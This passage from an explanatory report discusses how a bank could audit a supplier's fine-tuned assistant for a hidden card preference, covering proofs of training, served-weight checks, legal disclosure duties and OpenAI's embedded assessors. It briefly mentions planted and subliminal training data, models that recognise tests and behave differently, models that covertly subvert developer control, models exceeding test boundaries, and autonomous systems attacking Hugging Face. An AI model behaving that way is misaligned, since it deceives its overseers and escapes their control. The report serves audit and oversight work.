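The bank can compare behaviour instead. Suppose it trains five copies on the supplier's data with different random seeds, and they recommend the favoured card between 19% and 21% of the time. If the supplier's model recommends it 24% of the time, something other than the declared data and settings probably caused the rise. If the copies had also recommended it about 24% of the time, the cause would be in the data or the settings, even if nobody could find it by reading them. Repeating the training can therefore expose subliminal data that passed every filter. Nief and colleagues found that the strength of the subliminal effect depended much more on which numbers the teacher model wrote than on the training seed, so copies trained on the same data should mostly agree.

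A supplier could exploit the variation between seeds by training many models and delivering the one most favourable to the card. If honest training gives shares with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a supplier that chose from 100 models would gain about 2.5 points on average, even with clean data and the declared settings. To prevent this, the bank should choose the seed after the supplier has fixed everything else.

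### Proofs of training

The bank needs all the data to repeat the training, but the supplier may consider the data a trade secret or may have no right to share it. The supplier could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true, to show that it followed the declared recipe without disclosing its examples.

In proof-of-learning, an earlier idea from 2021, the developer saves records during training, and a verifier repeats some of the steps between them. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed tools for checking which data had gone into a model. Zero-knowledge systems for training, such as zkDL and Kaizen, followed in 2023 and 2024. They prove every training step, so they require a great deal of computation for large models.

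Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, reduce the cost by proving only changes to a LoRA adapter. The rest of the model must match a fingerprint of the base model. The method has five stages:

1. **Commit.** Before training, the supplier publishes fingerprints of the base model, the settings and the data. For the data it uses a Merkle tree, which combines the fingerprints of individual examples in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one remains. Changing any example would change that final fingerprint. With 200,000 examples, the supplier needs only 18 other fingerprints to show that a given example belongs to the set.
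2. **Sample.** A published seed determines which examples go into each training step, so the verifier can check the selection. The supplier can also keep the selection secret and prove only that every example came from the committed set.
3. **Prove each update.** For each step, the supplier proves that it calculated the change to the adapter correctly from those examples and settings. The proof system works with whole numbers, so the training uses rounded arithmetic and approximates some functions.
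4. **Combine.** Software merges the proofs of all the steps into one. Each step must start from the weights that the previous step produced, so the supplier can't leave out a step or insert one.
5. **Verify.** The bank checks the final proof against the published fingerprints and the adapter it received.

Akgül and colleagues report that proving a training step took 16.8 seconds on a server with several graphics processors, for a rank-8 adapter and texts of 2,048 tokens. At that rate, proving one pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 would take about 15 hours. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in 0.18 seconds. The approximations raised the model's perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, by 2.2%. When the researchers secretly changed the learning rate, the proof failed.

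The speed is hard to assess because the paper doesn't name the base model or give its size. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) lists 620 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier system that proves only that a language model's output is correct. A training step also has to calculate how to change the weights, for 64 texts at once, so 16.8 seconds would be surprising for a model of similar size. The paper reporting the 16.8 seconds also gives the wrong authors for some of the systems it builds on. Its design is worth understanding, but its reported performance needs to be confirmed on a named model.

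The supplier can tag each example and prove to the bank that no tag exceeded a quota, without revealing the examples. For instance, the bank could require that each of the five cards be recommended in no more than 20% of the examples that recommend a card. Someone the bank trusts would still have to check that the tags were right.

### A proof that doesn't cover training

ZKPROV is much cheaper because it doesn't prove the training steps. It involves an authority such as a hospital, which approves data sets, a provider that trains and runs the model, and a user. It works as follows:

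1. The authority signs a description of the data set that includes a fingerprint of its contents.
2. The provider fine-tunes the base model on the data and calculates the weight difference ΔW for each layer.
3. Software derives a list of numbers v for each layer from secret values linked to the signed description. The provider multiplies ΔW and v entry by entry and adds up the results to get a "binding value".
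4. When a user asks a question, the provider sends the answer with a proof that the signature is valid, that it calculated ΔW and the binding values correctly, and that the proof belongs to this question and answer.

Namazi and colleagues tested ZKPROV with a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a MacBook Air. One table gives 1.45 seconds to produce a proof for 32 layers, another gives 122 seconds for ZKPROV, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It also lists the same three timings for 8, 16 and 32 layers as for one, two and three data sets.

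A larger problem is that none of the protocol's checks requires ΔW to come from training on the described data, although the paper says that the proof ties the model to its training data. Suppose a layer had only three weights, with ΔW = (2, −1, 3) and v = (1, 4, 2). The binding value is 2 − 4 + 6 = 4. If the provider had trained on different data and got ΔW = (5, 0, 1), the binding value would be 7, and the proof would be just as valid. The formal definition of a forgery covers only a data description that the authority never signed, so it would not cover a provider that obtained a genuine signature and then trained on different data.

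The proof also doesn't show that the committed model produced the answer, because it includes the answer's text in a fingerprint but doesn't recompute the model's output. Namazi and colleagues suggest combining ZKPROV with separate proofs of training and of inference (running the finished model). Those other proofs would provide most of the evidence the bank needs.

A complete proof of training, like the one Akgül and colleagues describe, would establish that the declared data and recipe produced these weights, but not that the data was harmless. The data that made GPT-4.1's responses favorable to Reagan could receive a valid proof. So could data with 25 planted advertisements, unless someone had set a quota that the advertisements violated.

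### Which model is being served

A proof about one set of weights is of little use if customers get answers from another. If the bank runs the model itself, it can compare the fingerprint of the files on its servers with the fingerprint in the proof. If the supplier runs the model, the bank needs evidence that the supplier's computers, which it doesn't control, are using the weights covered by the proof.

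If the supplier provides logits and the bank has a copy of the audited model, the easiest check is to send the same prompts to the supplier's model and the copy, then compare the scores. Rounding causes small differences, but it should not consistently raise one card's score by 0.23. The bank should mix these prompts with real enquiries, because a supplier that recognised them could send them to the audited model and the real enquiries to another.

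Trusted hardware offers stronger evidence. Some processors have a protected area, called an enclave, that other software on the same machine isn't supposed to be able to alter. The processor can sign a statement of what it loaded there, and an outsider can check the signature. Akgül and colleagues used an enclave to certify their training software, which added 3% to 6% to the running time. An enclave could also certify the software that answers customers, and the bank would want the signed statement to cover the weights, the system prompt, and any steering vectors and filters. Namazi and colleagues point out that enclaves are vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing, and that users have to trust a central party.

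Zero-knowledge proofs of inference don't require trust in the hardware, but at 620 seconds each they are too slow to produce for every answer. The bank could instead ask for proofs of a random sample. If the supplier used a different model for 10% of its answers, 29 proofs would take about five hours and give a 95% chance of catching at least one of those answers. The supplier must commit to each answer, and to the random numbers used to choose its tokens, before it learns which answers the bank will check. Otherwise, it could rerun the audited model until the model produced the answer the customer had received.

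## What developers must document, and what auditors may see

Nearly every check described so far needs something the supplier controls, such as the training examples, the old model or a filter's logs. The supplier can refuse to share these unless a contract or a law requires it to. The bank writes its own contracts, so it should know what to ask for before it orders the correction.

### A declaration that an auditor can check

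A declaration is checkable if a stranger could use it to design a test that the correction might fail. "The advice is now equal" isn't precise enough for that. Neither is "nothing else has changed", since no test covers everything. The supplier can instead name the measurements that should stay the same and state how far each may move. A short specimen for the bank, with invented figures, might look like this:

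| Item | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Declared change | For applications that differ only in the customer's name, the assistant recommends what the base model recommends when the application carries no name. |
| Limits on everything else | On applications without names, each card's share stays within 2 percentage points of its share in the base model. Refusal rates and answer lengths stay within 5% of the base model's. |
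| Versions | Fingerprints of the base model, the adapter and the training software. The supplier keeps both models running for three years. |
| Training data | 10,000 examples: 2,000 by the supplier's staff and 8,000 by a named model, with the instructions it received. Each card appears in 19–21% of the recommendations. |
| Grading | The full instructions for every person and model that scored answers during training. |
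| Prompts, vectors and filters | System prompt and filter rules attached. No steering vector. |
| Commercial interests | One contractor, who wrote 500 examples, also works for the issuer of card C. Nobody else involved receives money from a card issuer. |
| Selection and tests | The supplier trained four versions and delivered the second. Results of all tests attached, including failures. |

The limits determine how much the audit costs. To confirm that a card's share has moved by less than δ, the bank needs about

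n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

answers from each model, where p is the card's usual share. The 1.645 holds the chance of passing a model exactly at the limit to 5%, and the 1.28 gives an unchanged model four chances in five of passing. For a share of 20%, a 2-point limit takes about 6,900 answers and a 3-point limit about 3,000. A model with the 4-point rise would almost certainly fail either test.

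The declaration should include the grading rules because the training examples may be harmless on their own. OpenAI traced both GPT-4o's sycophancy and its later models' references to goblins partly to the rewards it used in training, and nobody could have inferred those rewards from a list of prompts. The declaration should also include the number of versions trained, because a supplier that trains a hundred and delivers the one that most favours a card can gain a few points without changing the data.

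No test on the model can confirm the entry on commercial interests, but the entry helps the auditor decide what to test first. In the specimen, the bank would start with card C, which takes 1,680 answers from each model, whereas testing all five cards with a correction for multiple tests would take about 2,500. The entry also changes the legal position, because if a payment is discovered later, the bank can show that the supplier made a false statement, without having to prove what the weights do.

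A supplier can fill in every row and still lie. Fingerprints and proofs of training make some of these lies detectable, but only investigating the people involved would reveal others.

### Documents under the EU AI Act

No AI rule now in force would require the supplier to write such a declaration. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It requires documentation for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. This duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market.

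According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must keep two sets of documents up to date. One describes the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. The provider must give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The other goes to companies that build the model into their products, and covers the intended tasks, the technical requirements and the type, origin and selection of the training data. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from both unless the model poses a "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. All providers must publish a summary of their training content.

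Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that when the original developer corrects its own model, the Commission treats the correction as part of the same model's lifecycle and never as a new model, so the developer must update the existing documents. Annex XI of the Act, which lists what the AI Office may see, includes what the model is designed to optimise for. A deliberate preference for one card arguably counts. The developer could reply that a 4-point preference is too small to count, and the text sets no threshold. Annex XII, the list for companies that build on the model, has no such item, so a bank that built its assistant on the model would learn where the training data came from but not what the training rewarded.

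The position is weaker still when somebody else does the fine-tuning, as in the bank's case. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Engineers usually estimate that figure as six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a fine-tune that makes three passes over 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each:

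original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

fine-tune: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10⁶) ≈ 7 × 10¹⁷ operations

The fine-tune uses a millionth of the computing power used to train the original model, and would have to be more than 300,000 times larger to reach the threshold. These rules therefore don't require the supplier to give anyone any documents.

The Commission set a high computing-power threshold to spare small developers the paperwork, and acknowledges that most fine-tunes will fall below it. But computing power is a poor measure of what a fine-tune can hide. Chaudhari and colleagues needed only 25 planted examples to make a model advertise. A company above the threshold must document only the changes it made and the new data it used, which is close to what an auditor of a correction would want to read.

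The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes. Article 92 of the Act also lets it evaluate a model directly, if necessary with access to the source code, when the documents aren't enough to determine whether a provider complies. The AI Office has mostly held technical discussions with companies, as CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports, and it expects to use its formal powers only when cooperation fails.

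Stricter duties apply to "high-risk" systems, but the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them for most uses until December 2027. An assistant that judged creditworthiness would be high-risk, while one that only suggests cards may not be. The amendment also allows companies to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The bank may need such data to check whether its made-up names produce the same results as real customers' names.

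### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses of AI, whatever the size of the model or the fine-tune. Since February 2025 it has prohibited systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's decisions, when this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's aim or only its effect.

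It is unclear whether the bank's assistant would break this rule. A hidden, paid-for preference could qualify as a deceptive technique, but harm is harder to establish. If the favoured card cost €30 a year more than the alternatives, the 40,000 customers steered towards it in a million recommendations would lose €1.2 million a year in total, but only €30 each. The Act counts harm to groups as well as to individuals, so a regulator could try to add up the losses, but the Act gives no figure for what makes harm "significant".

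The ban also doesn't require anyone to report anything. A national regulator would have to discover the preference itself, and the bank's customers have no reason to complain because each sees only one reasonable recommendation.

### What US agencies ask vendors

The United States has no general counterpart to the EU's documentation duties, but the federal government sets conditions as a buyer. In the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies what to request from companies that sell them language models. The memo carries out an executive order against "woke AI", which requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

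Agencies must always request an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. If an agency thinks it needs more, it can also ask about training that affects accuracy, system prompts, the kinds of output that filters restrict and the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics.

Under one item in this optional group, an agency can ask a vendor that didn't develop the model to disclose any classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning or filters it has added. This description fits the bank's supplier well. If a federal agency bought the assistant and made this request, the supplier would have to disclose that a fine-tune exists. The memo doesn't specify how much detail the vendor must give, so one line about equal treatment might be enough. The item also doesn't cover vendors that developed the model themselves.

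The memo doesn't mention commercial bias. An agency could argue that a hidden preference for a card violates the principle of truthfulness, which calls for objectivity. But that principle concerns requests for facts and analysis, and the vendor could answer that a request for a recommendation is neither. If the agency won the argument, it would have leverage, because the memo directs agencies to make the disclosure requirements material to payment so that they can end a contract when a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

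The agency would have trouble gathering the evidence, because Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. That rules out most comparisons of weights and activations, although an agency could still count answers if the vendor kept the base model available. Hickok (2026), writing in *Lawfare*, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest when they extend them. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

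### Advertising law

Laws on hidden advertising predate chatbots, but they suit the bank's problem better than most AI rules because they concern payment. In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats a trader's failure to reveal commercial intent as misleading if it could change a consumer's decision. It also lists concealing payment for a higher ranking in search results as a practice that is always unfair. The directive defines ranking as the prominence a trader gives to products, whatever the technology, so a chatbot's recommendation could plausibly count. It is less clear that asking an assistant for advice counts as a "search query".

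In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. Under the commission's Endorsement Guides, anyone who endorses a product should disclose any connection with the seller that the audience wouldn't expect, such as payment. The Act exempts banks, whose own regulators enforce similar rules, but it would cover the supplier.

Under both systems, a company that takes money from a card issuer to favour its card generally has to tell the customer. It doesn't have to tell a regulator or explain how the model was trained. Consumer authorities can demand contracts and payment records, which would reveal intent as no test of the weights can. But they first need a reason to open an investigation, and the only one available may be the bank's own count of recommendations.

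These laws don't cover the preference if nobody paid for it. A contractor who used the first card that came to mind would have nothing to disclose, even though the customers lose just as much. Even where the laws do require disclosure, it may do little good, since many readers in the bookselling experiment bought books they knew were sponsored.

Mayer Brown reports that the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines on transparency require an AI agent to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it acts. The bank's assistant would presumably comply by naming the bank. The rule would be harder to apply to a card issuer that had influenced the training, because the assistant doesn't formally act for the issuer.

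### System cards and promises about advertising

Developers also publish documents voluntarily, such as the system card that accompanies a new model and typically summarises its training, known risks and test results. Developers write these cards for the public, so they seldom include the detail an auditor would need. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which assessed the company's disclosures about its 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, gave no credit for disclosing how OpenAI acquired its data, because the system card described this only in general terms.

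A system card can report a relevant comparison, as Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with a test that amplified the differences between two models. But Anthropic chose the test, and readers could not repeat it without both models' logits.

Companies have made more specific promises about advertising. OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would carry no ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers. In effect, each company is declaring that something stays unchanged.

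An outsider could check part of OpenAI's promise by putting the same questions to accounts that see ads and accounts that don't. A difference larger than chance would be evidence that the advertising system affects the answers. But if training had given the model a preference for an advertiser, that preference would appear in both sets of answers, and the comparison wouldn't reveal it. To detect it, an auditor would need the training data and grading rules, or a version of the model from before the company sold ads. The promise covers only ads, so a commission on purchases or a partnership with a retailer would need a separate promise.

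### How much access an audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, the 2024 paper whose levels of access the first section described, makes the general case for giving auditors more access. An auditor who can only question a model may miss a failure, or find one without learning much about its cause. An auditor with the weights can search for failures more efficiently, and development records help show where to look.

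Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against testing only the finished model, even with good access. Apollo, which tests models for deception, points out that some of the worst failures could happen while a company is still using a model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

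Deeper access doesn't have to include the weights, since the training data seems to have mattered more in the 2025 auditing game. Chat access is enough for the bank's 4-point preference, as long as it includes the base model.

Developers don't dispute that outside tests are useful. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes them as a protection against "self-confirmation", the tendency of developers to find what they expect in their own work. Their objections concern what could leak or go wrong. A copy of the weights is very valuable to a competitor, and training data and grading methods are trade secrets. Testing can also be dangerous. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) disclosed that two outside testers had reported incidents in which models went beyond a test's intended boundaries. Some such tests deliberately run models with weakened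 safeguards.

One option is for auditors to work inside the developer's company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper, argues that this can give them deeper access under stronger security controls. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. This arrangement protects well against theft of the model's weights, because they never leave the building, but it protects trade secrets less well, because an auditor may have to reveal some of them to publish convincing evidence.

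### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's programme is its first large test of this idea. It came after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Anthropic then pledged to host outside evaluators and give them the same access as employees. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access".

The programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November has four assessors with separate tasks:

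| Assessor | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitors | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |
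| Goodfire | Analyse the models' internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model's answers earn rewards.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its team's access in unusual detail. The team can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. It can also review selected internal tests and a large number of old transcripts. Transluce notes that this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the team's members and decides on any request for further access. It can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to a safety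 committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce's best protection is the right to describe the restrictions. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Apollo's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), also prevent OpenAI from removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The bank could copy the useful part of these terms by requiring its auditor to list every request the supplier refused.

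Critics objected to the programme within days. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read employees' Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as valuable and voluntary, but considers it well short of what Altman promised.

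Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, joined the dispute in early December, writing that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale judged the access insufficient for the claims Apollo is supposed to assess. Apollo had already said that the original terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

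The two accounts may be compatible, since Chen was describing initial access and Meinke was describing the whole assignment. In its announcement, OpenAI promised Apollo "selected" models and "relevant" training data for the first stage, but those words are too vague to settle the matter.

The assessors have not announced commercial influence as a subject, although Transluce's review of tests for manipulation could touch on it. Apollo Research will examine four claims, all about models that subvert their developers' control. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising every assessment around a claim that the developer states and evaluators try to verify or falsify. OpenAI's promise about advertising would suit that format. The claim could be that no training data, grading rule or filter favours a company that pays OpenAI. An assessor could start to test it with the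 kinds of records OpenAI has offered Apollo, which include training data and a log of interventions during training.
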